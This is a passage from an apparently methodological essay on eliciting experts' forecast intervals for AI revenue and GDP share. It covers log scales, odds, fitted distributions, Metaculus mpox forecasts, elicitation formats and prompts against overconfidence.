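A slider with log spacing requires no arithmetic, so it can work for a panel with mixed backgrounds. Its weakness is that the same movement of the handle covers more dollars at the high end than at the low end. On the slider in the table, the last tenth of the length runs from $500 billion to $1 trillion, which is half of the dollar range.

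Whichever format a survey uses, the form can show each answer in the other formats before the expert submits it. An expert who entered an upper end of $32 billion would see that this is five times today's revenue, or a doubling every five months. If either description seems absurd or surprisingly modest, the expert can change the answer.

### Shares of GDP and odds

Multiples stop working for shares that are already large, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. Odds, which are the share divided by the remainder, avoid this problem. If AI makes up 2 percent of GDP, its odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

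Suppose an expert's best guess for AI's future share of GDP is 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, and the expert allows for a factor of 5 in the odds either way. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 49, or a share of 9.3 percent. Dividing by 5 gives odds of 1 to 245, or a share of 0.4 percent. Adding and subtracting 2 percentage points would instead give a range of 0 to 4 percent, which includes the possibility that AI produces nothing but excludes any share more than double the best guess.

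When a share is small, multiplying the share and multiplying its odds give almost the same answer. Multiplying a share of 2 percent by 5 gives 10 percent, and multiplying its odds by 5 gives 9.3 percent. The two methods diverge as the share grows. Around a best guess of 40 percent, a factor of 5 in the odds in either direction gives a range of 12 to 77 percent, while multiplying the share by 5 gives an impossible 200 percent.

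Few people outside betting and statistics think in odds. An organiser can ask experts for percentages, convert the answers to odds, and use the odds only to check whether an expert's range is too narrow on one side.

The choice of scale matters less than the definition of AI output. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, for example, AI developers might have sales of $150 billion and pay $90 billion of that to other companies for computing.

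| What counts as AI output | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' sales minus what they pay for computing | $60bn | 0.2% |
| Developers' sales | $150bn | 0.5% |
| Spending on AI chips, data centres and software | $600bn | 2% |
| Everything workers produce in the hours when they use AI | $1,800bn | 6% |

These invented figures differ by a factor of 30, more than the factor of 23 between the ends of the expert's interval. GDP counts only the value that each business adds, so the first row is closest to how statisticians measure an industry. The second is easier to find in company reports, but dividing sales by GDP mixes two kinds of quantity. If a survey leaves the definition open, experts who agree about the future may give intervals that do not overlap. An expert who picks one definition without saying so will also give a range that is too narrow for the question as written.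 Organisers also need to say whether a company's foreign sales count towards a national share.

### Log scales in the mpox outbreak

No published experiment seems to have put the same forecasting questions to similar people on both a log scale and an ordinary one. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of the 2022 mpox outbreak. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus. The site used a log scale for three questions about the number of cases in Europe, the United States and Canada, and an ordinary scale for two questions about how many countries and how many American states would report a case.

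The researchers compared the group's forecasts with those of a simple model that assumed no trend. Relative to this model, the log-scale forecasts did somewhat better than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two sets of questions covered different subjects. The number of American states with a case has a low maximum, while the number of cases could keep multiplying.

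McAndrew and colleagues suspect that the log scale produced wider forecasts than people intended. A Metaculus forecaster sets a curve by sliding one marker for its centre and two for its width. The curve can look like a neat hump on a log scale but have a long tail of high values in ordinary numbers. The tail improved forecasters' scores because the outbreak they were predicting grew larger than most of them expected, and the tail reached the true figures. If the outbreak had quickly died out, it would have worsened their scores.

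The low ends of the forecasts suggest that some of the width was unintended. One week before the Canadian question closed, Canada had already reported 260 cases. The total could hardly fall, yet the group's forecast gave a 10 percent chance of a final figure below 38. A log scale gives small numbers a lot of space. On a slider from 1 to 10,000, for instance, values below 260 take up 60 percent of the length, but less than 3 percent on an ordinary scale. Metaculus also did not let forecasters rule out any part of the range completely, which may have contributed. McAndrew and colleagues recommend that forecasters first mark the range of values they consider possible and then shape a curve within it.

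The log scale did not correct the centre of the forecasts either, as most people's medians were too low. In forecasts one to three weeks ahead, the value a forecaster treated as most likely was closely related to the latest reported number of cases. Apparently, people can stay close to the current figure even on a log scale, just as the language models that answered in powers of ten still gave intervals that were too narrow.

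### The expert's answer and the fitted curve

Metaculus's log scale changed both what forecasters saw and the shape of the curve the site drew from their settings. The mpox data cannot separate these effects, but a survey can if organisers randomly give half the experts a form with an ordinary scale and half a form with a log scale. Organisers would compare the experts' stated fractiles with the outcomes before fitting any curve, so a difference in hit rates would come from how people think or respond. They would then fit two different curves to the same answers to measure how much the choice of curve affects the hit rates.

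The choice of curve to fit through an expert's 5th and 95th fractiles has no effect on the hit rate of the 90 percent interval, but it affects nearly everything else. Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, lets users type a range such as "8 to 32". According to *Input Types*, the software can treat the range as a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. In a uniform distribution, every value in the range is equally likely and no others are possible.

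| Reading of "8 to 32" | Median | Mean | Chance of a value above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 | 20 | None |
| Normal | 20 | 20 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Lognormal | 16 | 17.5 | About 1 in 300 |

Normal and lognormal distributions differ more as the range widens. If an expert gives a range of 10 to 1,000, the normal distribution has a median of 505 and a 5 percent chance of a negative value, while the lognormal has a median of 100. For a share, Guesstimate can use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100 percent.

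Fitting a lognormal distribution to a 90 percent interval from a to b takes two steps. The centre and spread of the logarithm are

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2 and σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29.

A lognormal distribution with 5th percentile a and 95th percentile b has σ = ln(b/a)/3.29, where 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between those percentiles in a normal distribution. Its median is √(ab), and its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). For a range of 8 to 32, σ is 0.42, the median is 16, and the mean is 17.5.

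A lognormal curve fitted to a range from a to b has a median of √(ab). Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* notes that such a curve may be appropriate when the best estimate is close to that value. FutureSearch's 2025 forecast for OpenAI fails this test, because its range of $11 billion to $70 billion gives a median of about $28 billion, while its stated median was $39 billion. An analyst who fitted a lognormal curve to that range would lower the median by nearly 30 percent without the forecaster's agreement.

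When the test fails, an analyst can fit the two halves of the distribution separately or report the stated fractiles. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of procedures for questioning groups of experts, comes with software that fits several curves, including the lognormal, to the same answers, so experts can see the consequences of each and object. The European Food Safety Authority includes the Sheffield method in its 2014 guidance on expert elicitation.

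The choice of curve affects the mean more than any other figure. The next table compares the lognormal with the logistic curve that Metaculus used, drawn on a log scale without upper or lower limits. The logistic looks much like a bell curve but has heavier tails.

| Distance from the median to each end of the 90 percent interval | Lognormal: mean ÷ median | Logistic on a log scale: mean ÷ median |
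|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Factor of 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Factor of 30 | 8.5 | Infinite |

In every row the two curves agree on the 5th, 50th and 95th fractiles. But in the last row the logistic curve gives an infinite mean, as it does whenever the 95th fractile is at least 19 times the median. Nothing the expert said justifies this result, which comes entirely from the shape of the curve beyond the 95th fractile.

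In *Prior Models For Positive Spaces*, Betancourt (2025) writes that the exact shape of the tails often makes little difference, but that very heavy tails can produce rare extreme values that cause problems in practice. The tails do matter for a budget based on a mean. If a forecast's mean is much higher than its median, the publisher should report both and show how the mean changes when the distribution is cut off at a physical or economic limit.

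The "most likely" value also depends on the scale. A lognormal curve with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 1,000 peaks at 100 on a log scale but at about 14 on an ordinary one. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore answer 100 and 14 when asked for the most likely value. A survey should instead ask for the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, which is 100 on both scales.

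### Zero as a possible value

A log scale cannot include zero, because repeated halving never reaches it. Yet the true value can be zero, as when a company closes and has no revenue or a planned technology never comes into use. If a form rejects zero, experts who consider it possible have to enter a tiny number instead. A lower end of $1 or $1,000 for a company's revenue is a sign that this has happened, and a lognormal curve fitted to such a range will be far too wide.

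The remedy is to ask separately how likely the value is to be zero and what the 90 percent interval is if it is not. Suppose an expert sees a 10 percent chance that a start-up will close, and gives a 90 percent interval of $20 million to $500 million for its revenue if it survives. That interval has only an 81 percent chance of containing the revenue (90 percent of 90 percent), and the 5th percentile across all outcomes is zero. If an organiser publishes the interval without saying that it assumes survival, the expert will look overconfident.

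### Caps and displayed ranges

When a form sets a maximum answer, analysts can't tell whether an expert who enters it means that number or "at least that number". In Carlini's survey, answers to a question about revenue from AI workers clustered at the form's limit of $3 trillion. If revenue exceeds that limit, the experts who wanted to go higher will appear to have given intervals that were too low. Organisers can check for this problem by running a small trial before the real survey and looking for upper ends clustered at exactly the maximum.

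Metaculus deals with this by letting question writers leave either end of a range open, so that forecasters can give some probability to values beyond it. Metaculus gives the example of a question about American inflation in 2021 whose range stopped at 6.5 percent. The actual figure was higher, so the question resolved as "above 6.5". A closed end makes sense only when a value beyond it is impossible, as with a vote share above 100 percent.

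A scale with an open end still loses information. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site records how much probability a forecaster puts beyond the end but not how the forecaster spreads it out. An outcome beyond the end is therefore scored as a yes-or-no result. Someone who expected a figure just above the limit gets the same score as someone who expected ten times as much, if both gave the same probability. The forecasting organisation Swift Centre likewise lets forecasters state what percentage lies outside the range. For a survey of 90 percent intervals, this is enough only if an expert puts no more than 5 percent above the upper limit. Otherwise, the 95th percentile is off the scale, and the organiser has to ask for it as a number.

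The displayed range can also influence people whose answers don't reach its ends. The middle of a log slider from 1 to 1,000 is about 32. Extending the slider to 100,000 moves the middle to about 316, and on an ordinary scale from 1 to 1,000 it is about 500. An unsure expert who leaves the handle near the middle would therefore give a very different answer on each scale. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus tells writers to cover most possible outcomes, not just the most likely ones, but to make the range no wider than necessary. This helps keep the chart readable, but it also lets forecasters infer from the range what the question writer thinks is plausible.

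Another Metaculus question, from February 2025, shows how hard this influence is to detect. Nine forecasters predicted the combined revenue of the three AI companies at the end of that year, with a displayed range of $5 billion to $40 billion. The group put 5.1 percent of its probability below the range and 4.7 percent above it, so its 90 percent interval nearly matched the range on the screen. The question's writer may have judged the uncertainty well, or the forecasters may have taken the range as a hint. Organisers could find out by randomly assigning experts different upper limits, such as $40 billion and $400 billion, and checking whether the answers move with the limit. Or they could display no range and have experts type their numbers into empty boxes.

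## Choosing which fractiles to ask for, and in what order

A survey that has experts type numbers into empty boxes must also specify which numbers to give. It can ask for both ends of a 90 percent interval in one question, ask for each end separately, add a best guess, or have the expert assign probabilities to ready-made ranges. In some experiments, changing the format changed the hit rate by twenty percentage points or more.

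### One question, two or three

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared several ways of asking for an 80 percent interval. Applied to an AI company's revenue in three years' time, their questions would look roughly like this:

- One question: give a low and a high figure so that you are 80 percent sure revenue will fall between them.
- Two questions: give a figure so low that you are 90 percent sure revenue will be above it. Then give a figure so high that you are 90 percent sure revenue will be below it.
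- Three questions: the same two, plus a figure that revenue is equally likely to be above or below.

Dorst and Mandelkern report that intervals from the single question contained the true answer 39 percent of the time, and intervals from two questions 57 percent. If people's errors follow a bell curve, the intervals were only about 40 percent as wide as they should have been with one question and about 62 percent with two. So splitting the question seems to have widened the intervals by about half but still left them much too narrow. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (Olson, Twardy and colleagues, 2014) reports that asking three questions also raised the hit rate.

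Soll and Klayman's explanation is that a person who considers each end of a range separately searches memory twice and finds more varied evidence. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked some people only for the lower end and others only for the upper end. Intervals that combined the two groups' answers were wider than those of people who gave both ends.

In a later experiment, reported in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), 103 people forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Intervals built from separate questions about the 5th and 95th fractiles contained the outcome 74 percent of the time, no more often than intervals from a single question. The separate questions gave wider intervals on average (33 degrees Fahrenheit against 24), but a few extreme answers accounted for some of the difference. Each person also used every format, so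 one answer could have influenced the next.

Separate questions have another advantage when a quantity is skewed. A request for a 90 percent range does not specify how to split the remaining 10 percent between the two tails. Suppose an expert's beliefs about revenue follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $100 billion and a 95th fractile of $1,000 billion. The range from zero to the 90th fractile, about $600 billion, is a valid 90 percent interval. A power company that mistook $600 billion for the 95th fractile would plan for about $400 billion too little revenue.

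An organiser can also ask for forecasts at intermediate dates as well as the final one. Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* lists this among the methods that have modestly reduced overprecision, citing a 2011 study by Bearden and colleagues in which people forecast a value three months, six months and a year ahead. For fast-growing quantities, this might help people notice how uncertainty compounds.

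### Best guess first or limits first

Many protocols ask for the limits before the best guess to keep experts from anchoring on that guess. These include the Sheffield method and IDEA, both procedures for questioning groups of experts. If anchoring is a problem, intervals should be narrower when the best guess comes first.

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found that people's ranges contained the answer more often when they wrote down a best guess first. People who gave 90 percent ranges for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, without first writing a guess captured the answer about 35 percent of the time. Among those who wrote one down, the rate was about 43 percent. Telling people to think of a guess without writing it down made no difference, and neither did showing them somebody else's guess.

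One of the experiments suggests why. People who had written their own guess rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for people with no guess and 5.1 for people who had seen another person's guess. Committing to a number may remind people how little they know, while seeing another person's number reassures them. That is a reason to keep other experts' estimates off the form until each expert has answered.

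Later experiments have mostly found that order makes little difference. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test. In three experiments, 550 people estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones in the head. They gave a lowest and highest plausible value and their confidence in that interval, with a best guess either before or after. The researchers then converted every interval to an 80 percent interval.

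| Experiment | People | Average width, guess first | Average width, guess last | Hit rate, guess first | Hit rate, guess last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 42.0 points | 42.7 points | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 217 | 43.6 points | 41.4 points | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 38.6 points | 41.9 points | 60.5% | 64.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Putting the best guess last might still help by two or three points, but that would be small compared with the shortfall of 12 to 20 points that remained in either order. The best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last.

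Other results are mixed. Soll and Klayman found the same hit rates whether people gave the median before, between or after the two ends of the range. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, found no significant effect of an initial best guess when students estimated the number of circles on a screen. They also report that Russo and Schoemaker had earlier found the narrowing that anchoring predicts, while Juslin and colleagues had found the opposite. They point out that Block and Harper used paper booklets, which could not make people answer in the printed order.

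These studies don't settle whether to ask for the limits first when the quantity is something like AI revenue. Mandel and colleagues used only percentages, which run from 0 to 100. One version of the argument for asking for limits first is that people start from the ends of the scale and work inward. Revenue has no upper end, so an expert asked first for the highest plausible figure may start from today's revenue and work upward instead.

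In Block and Harper's data, people who wrote down a best guess put the lower end of their 90 percent range an average factor of 2.2 below it and the upper end an average factor of 2.1 above it. They seem to have multiplied rather than added without being prompted, yet most of their ranges still missed the true value. The true values only ran from about 4 to 229, so people might behave differently with billions, but the result suggests that a ratio format alone won't make ranges wide enough.

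A survey that asks for five fractiles, as the XPT did, must also ask for either the quartiles or the extremes first. The experiments above did not vary this order. By the anchoring argument, the extremes should come first, since a person who has just given the 25th and 75th fractiles may not move far beyond them. In either order, the two pairs can be checked against each other. Suppose an expert gives a median of 100, quartiles of 60 and 170, and 5th and 95th fractiles of 40 and 250. On a log scale, the 5th and 95th fractiles are about 1.8 times as far from the median as the quartiles are. A bell curve on that scale would put them 2.44 times as far, at 29 and 365. The expert may have a good reason for thin tails, such as a physical limit. Otherwise, the expert should decide which pair to change.

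### Letting experts choose their own confidence level

In four-step elicitation, the expert sets the confidence level instead of the organiser. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, and then says how likely the interval is to contain the truth. An expert might answer $40 billion, $400 billion, $100 billion and 60 percent.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared this with a three-step procedure in which the organiser fixes the level in advance. Forty-five specialists in epidemiology and public health predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80 percent intervals contained the true value 68.1 percent of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 points (95 percent confidence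 interval 3.5 to 20.3).

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies used different people and questions. Two of their own studies, with 58 experts in total, compared four steps with three directly. Four steps did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

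Letting people name their own confidence level doesn't guarantee that the level is right. Members of the public who answered similar questions in Mandel and colleagues' experiments had hit rates of 62 to 67 percent for 80 percent intervals, almost as high as the specialists'. But their intervals covered about two-fifths of a scale that ended at 100, so many of the hits would have come by luck. The students who counted circles also chose their own ranges, then rated their confidence in them. They were 75.5 percent confident on average, but their ranges contained the true number 27 percent of the time.

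The procedure also produces intervals at many different levels, which an organiser has to convert before comparing them. Mandel and colleagues used a simple proportional rule. If L, B and U are the lower limit, best guess and upper limit, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the level wanted, then

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C.

For the expert above, S/C is 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from $60 billion to $90 billion below the best guess, and the upper end from $300 billion to $450 billion above it. If the expert had been 50 percent confident, the factor would have been 1.8 and the lower end would have been minus $8 billion.

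Applying the rule to logarithms avoids negative revenue, but stretching an interval in proportion to confidence is still correct only if probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess. Under a bell curve, where probability thins out towards the ends, a 60 percent interval must be stretched by a factor of 1.95 to become a 90 percent interval. The rule stretches it by only 1.5, which gives an interval with a 79 percent chance of containing the true value.

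| How the organiser converts the interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| As stated, at 60 percent confidence | $40bn | $400bn |
| To 90 percent, in proportion, in dollars | $10bn | $550bn |
| To 90 percent, in proportion, on a log scale | $25bn | $800bn |
| To 90 percent, bell curve on a log scale | $17bn | $1,500bn |

The same expert answers give converted upper ends that vary almost threefold, depending on the conversion rule. The choice of rule hardly mattered in Mandel and colleagues' experiments, because people's stated confidence averaged about 74 percent, close to the target of 80. Assuming a bell curve, the proportional rule would have lowered their hit rate by about two percentage points.

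Even the last row of the table splits the expert's 40 percent of doubt equally, with 20 percent below $40 billion and 20 percent above $400 billion. An expert on a fast-growing company might see a 15 percent chance of a lower figure and a 25 percent chance of a higher one. Fitting each side separately, with the best guess as the median, gives a range of $23 billion to $2,900 billion. For skewed quantities, four-step elicitation needs a fifth question about how much of the remaining probability lies above the upper limit. The organiser should also show the expert the converted interval, since one of its limits may be a figure the expert would never have given.

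### Judging an interval instead of producing one

The last of the four steps draws on a finding in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004). People were overconfident when they produced intervals, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they estimated the probability that the same intervals contained the answer. The naive sampling model predicts this difference. But experts probably benefit less when they estimate the probability for an interval they have just produced, because they may still have the same few remembered cases in mind.

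Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned the finding into a procedure, which Haran and colleagues describe. The organiser sets a target probability, such as 90 percent, and a computer shows the expert an interval around some starting value. The expert says how likely the interval is to contain the truth. The computer then widens the interval if the answer is below 90 percent or narrows it if the answer is above, and repeats the question until the answer matches the target. With revenue on a log scale, an expert might give $50 billion to $200 billion a 45 percent chance, $25 billion to $400 billion a 75 percent chance, and $12 billion to $800 billion a 90 percent chance. The computer would record the last interval.

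Intervals from this procedure were less overprecise than intervals that people produced directly, but the improvement did not last when people went back to an ordinary format. Some bias can probably return within the procedure too. If an expert's ratings vary by chance, one of the narrower intervals will sometimes get a rating of 90 percent, and the computer will stop there. Asking the expert to rate the final interval again after a few other questions would be an easy safeguard.

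The students who counted circles also tried a method that did not ask them for limits. A computer showed them ten pairs of numbers between 0 and 400. For each pair, they said which number was closer to the true count and how sure they were. The computer then made a range from every value that their answers had not ruled out. These ranges contained the true number 91 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for ranges that the students gave directly. Much of that gain came from starting with the whole scale and discarding values only when a student claimed to be certain. But the method also gave better best guesses, which had a correlation of 0.64 with the true number, while the direct estimates were almost unrelated to it. *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, a later set of four experiments, again found less overconfidence with this method than with eight direct formats, including in a forecasting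 task.

For an unbounded quantity, someone has to choose the starting scale. "Closer" is also ambiguous when numbers differ greatly in size. Revenue of $200 billion is closer to $10 billion than to $1,000 billion by difference, but closer to $1,000 billion by ratio. Asking whether revenue will be above or below a single figure avoids this ambiguity.

### Dividing the whole range into bins

Haran and colleagues developed SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). The expert sees the full range of possible values divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, with the total fixed at 100 percent. To obtain a 90 percent interval, a computer starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins, or parts of them, until it reaches 90 percent. This finds a short interval, not the 5th and 95th fractiles, so an organiser who wants those fractiles has to read them from the cumulative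 probabilities.

| What people estimated | People | Hit rate with bins | Hit rate with a direct 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 88% | 74% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 74% | 29% |
| Years when American presidents were first elected | 334 | 77% | 54% |

The Washington result probably overstates the method's advantage. Actual temperatures were between 31 and 40 degrees Fahrenheit, and both sets of bins, one from −15 to 84 and one from −65 to 134, were centred on about 35. People who gave direct intervals saw no bins. Haran and colleagues acknowledge that people may take the end bins as a hint about what is reasonable, but found that the bins did not make the midpoints of people's intervals significantly more accurate. In the experiment on presidents, where everyone knew that the answer lay between 1900 and 1999,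 the advantage of bins was 23 points, compared with 45 in the Washington experiment.

Hu and Simmons (2023) give another reason for doubt in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* People who see a row of bins may feel that they should put something in each one, even those they consider impossible. Suppose an expert is certain that revenue will be between $10 billion and $100 billion, but feels obliged to give 2 percent to each of three higher bins that start at $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The 95th fractile then rises to about $320 billion, which the expert considers impossible.

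To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered experiments with 11,157 participants, people predicted football results or other people's preferences. Some then filled in a probability distribution, and everyone said how confident they were that their prediction was right or nearly right. Filling in a distribution sometimes had no effect, but it usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already thought. Hu and Simmons had presented this work earlier as *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2021).

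These experiments undermine the idea that bins make people more open-minded, but they don't contradict the table above, because they did not measure the hit rates of intervals. Haran and colleagues had supported the idea by finding that people gave wider ordinary intervals after using bins (21 years against 16 for the presidents), but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this. When experts widen their ranges out of politeness, the hit rate rises, but the extra width doesn't reflect what they know. Bins also don't reliably remove overconfidence. Soll and colleagues found that people using them were still overconfident by about ten points.

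Unbounded quantities make the method harder to use. Haran recommends bins that cover all plausible values, with an extra bin at each end for anything more extreme. But the organiser would then have to decide which values are plausible, which is what the experts are being asked to judge. The end bins also lose information, as any open-ended scale does. Soll and colleagues avoided the standard deviation in their study partly because it depends on assumptions about these bins.

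The size of the bins also affects the answers. In the Washington experiment, people with ten bins put some probability in 4.2 of them on average, and people with twenty smaller bins used 6.4. The extra bins they used didn't make up for the smaller size, so their intervals were narrower. The effect could be very large for a quantity that spans orders of magnitude, because five bins span a factor of 32 if each covers a doubling and a factor of 100,000 if each covers a factor of ten.

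An organiser who still wants to use bins can first ask each expert for the lowest and highest figures they consider realistic, then set a range of bins that extends well past all the answers.

### Asking for 50, 70 or 90 percent

People seem to give much the same range whatever confidence level a survey requests. Teigen and Jørgensen found this, and Block and Harper's results fit it. For unfamiliar quantities, when people gave no best guess, their ranges contained the true value about 35 percent of the time, whether they were asked for 50 percent or 90 percent ranges. The ratio of the upper end to the lower end was also similar, mostly between 3 and 4 at both levels. The two levels were tested in separate experiments, but the results are hard to reconcile with people taking the stated level seriously.

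If the width of an interval hardly changes with the confidence level requested, it will be right at some level. Budescu and Du (2007) found that level to be about 70 percent in a study of investors, whose 90 percent intervals were too narrow and 50 percent intervals too wide. In a comment on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Dorst relays Don Moore's report of unpublished studies in which 20 percent intervals were also too wide.

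The confidence level at which people are well calibrated depends on how much they know about the question, so 70 percent intervals are not always trustworthy. In Block and Harper's experiments, people's ranges for unfamiliar quantities would have been well calibrated if they had stated about 35 percent confidence in them. In Mandel and colleagues' study, people chose their own confidence levels, which averaged between 71 and 77 percent, and were still overconfident.

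A better argument for asking for a moderate level is that an organiser can widen the answer into a range for a higher level. If an expert gives a 70 percent interval from half the median to twice the median, fitting a lognormal distribution gives a 90 percent interval from a third of the median to three times the median. This can help even when the original interval is too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, making the 50 percent ranges that contained the answer 35 percent of the time 2.44 times as long on that scale would raise their hit rate to about 73 percent. When people gave 90 percent ranges directly, the hit rate was about 35 percent.

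Real errors often have heavier tails than a bell curve, so the gain would probably be smaller. Stretching the quartiles also assumes that the extremes are a scaled-up version of the middle. An expert's quartiles for AI revenue might reflect ordinary doubts about prices and competition, while the 95th fractile depends on whether AI agents start to replace workers on a large scale. The quartiles can't show how likely the expert thinks that is. Researchers who need the 95th fractile should therefore ask for it and use the quartiles as a check.

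### Comparing the formats

| Format | Answers for each quantity | Evidence of improvement | Fit to unbounded quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question for the range | 2 | The usual baseline | Poor, because it does not say how much probability to leave at each end |
| Separate questions for the two ends | 2 | Hit rate 18 points higher in one experiment, no higher in another | Good |
| Two ends and a median | 3 | Higher hit rate than one question; order matters little | Good, and the median shows any skew |
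| Four steps | 4 | 68% hit rate for 80% intervals; uncertain advantage over three steps | Fair, because conversion to 90% depends on the assumed shape |
| Judging intervals until one fits | Several rounds | Less overprecision than direct intervals | Good on a log scale, but needs software and a starting interval |
| Bins | About 8 to 20 | Hit rate 15 to 45 points higher, perhaps partly an artefact | Poor if experts put much probability in the end bins |

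Extra questions can drive people away. Olson and colleagues randomly assigned people who registered for a forecasting market to an ordinary form or to one that required lowest, highest and best estimates before they could trade. Of the 1,276 people given the ordinary form, 145 went on to make a forecast in the market. Of the 1,275 given the longer form, 412 gave at least one set of estimates, but only 80 went on to make a forecast in the market, and their forecasts there were not significantly more accurate. The forecasts were probabilities of events, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of extra effort than about intervals. Similarly, only about a third of AI Digest's participants gave the optional intervals.

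Asking for more answers also leads to more mistakes. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, about a quarter of the answer sets were incomplete or inconsistent, such as those with a best guess outside the limits. The share fell to 11 percent in the third experiment, after the researchers moved the task to the start of the survey and added reminders. An online form can catch most such errors by rejecting a lower limit above the median or an upper limit below it.

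A survey of AI quantities with dozens of questions makes the best use of the experts' time by asking separately for the 5th and 95th fractiles, along with a written median. Either order is defensible. A paid panel that will answer only a few important questions can also give quartiles, or judge a series of intervals.

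## Prompts and training meant to widen intervals

After choosing which fractiles to ask for, organisers can try to change how experts think about them. Some add a sentence or two to the form, and others have experts practise on questions with known answers. The table gives possible wording for a question about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2029.

| What the expert does | Sample wording |
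|---|---|
| Heeds a warning | "Most people give ranges that are too narrow. Make sure yours is wide enough." |
| Gives reasons against the estimate | "Give two reasons why revenue might be far from your median." |
| Lists unknowns | "Name two things you don't know that would help you most with this forecast." |
| Divides the period | "Before you answer for December 2029, think about December 2027 and December 2028." |
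| Imagines a miss | "Suppose revenue is above your upper figure. How did that happen? Do you want to change the figure?" (Then the same for the lower figure.) |
| Questions an assumption | "Which assumption matters most to your forecast? What would your range be if it were false?" |

The evidence for these is uneven, because several of the tests did not involve intervals at all.

### Warnings

Block and Harper found in a preliminary experiment that telling people about overconfidence had no effect. They then explicitly warned 50 students not to be too confident and compared them with 50 students who got no warning. All the students gave ranges meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. For unfamiliar quantities, the ranges contained the true value 38.3 percent of the time with the warning and 28.7 percent without it.

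The warning helped, but the warned students' ranges still contained the true value well under 50 percent of the time. The upper ends of their ranges averaged 4.4 times the lower ends, compared with 3.6 times for the unwarned students, a difference that could be due to chance. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the ratio would have needed to be about 7 for half of the warned students' ranges to contain the true value. The warning also seems to have affected answers that needed no correction. For familiar quantities, such as the height of a soft-drink can, the hit rate was 49.3 percent without a warning and 54.3 percent with one.

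Alpert and Raiffa urged people to spread their extreme fractiles and gave them detailed feedback on how badly people usually do. This had about the same effect as Block and Harper's warning, raising the hit rate of 50 percent ranges from 33 to 43 percent. Block and Harper's questions all had small answers, so their result doesn't show what a warning would do for quantities in the billions.

### Counter-reasons and unknowns

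Warning experts doesn't show them what they have overlooked. In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried a more specific prompt, asking people to choose between two answers and then list reasons for the one they had rejected. The share of correct answers rose from 62.9 to 69.7 percent, apparently because some people realised the other answer was better.

Asking forecasters to consider the alternative is hard when they are estimating a quantity, because a forecast of $300 billion has no single alternative. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, tested a prompt that doesn't need one, asking people to write down two missing facts that would help them answer. In one experiment, 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight general-knowledge questions, each with four options.

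| Prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Asking people to list unknowns lowered their confidence, while asking them to list reasons for another answer improved their accuracy without changing their confidence. The two prompts could therefore work well together, but the researchers did not test the combination.

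A further experiment with 250 people suggests that listing unknowns lowers confidence mainly on topics where people are overconfident. Their excess confidence fell from 15.3 to 6.8 points on such topics, which included the calories in food, but barely changed on topics where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. A prompt that worked this selectively would be much better than a general warning. But the difference between the two kinds of topic was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and everyone answered the unprompted questions first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

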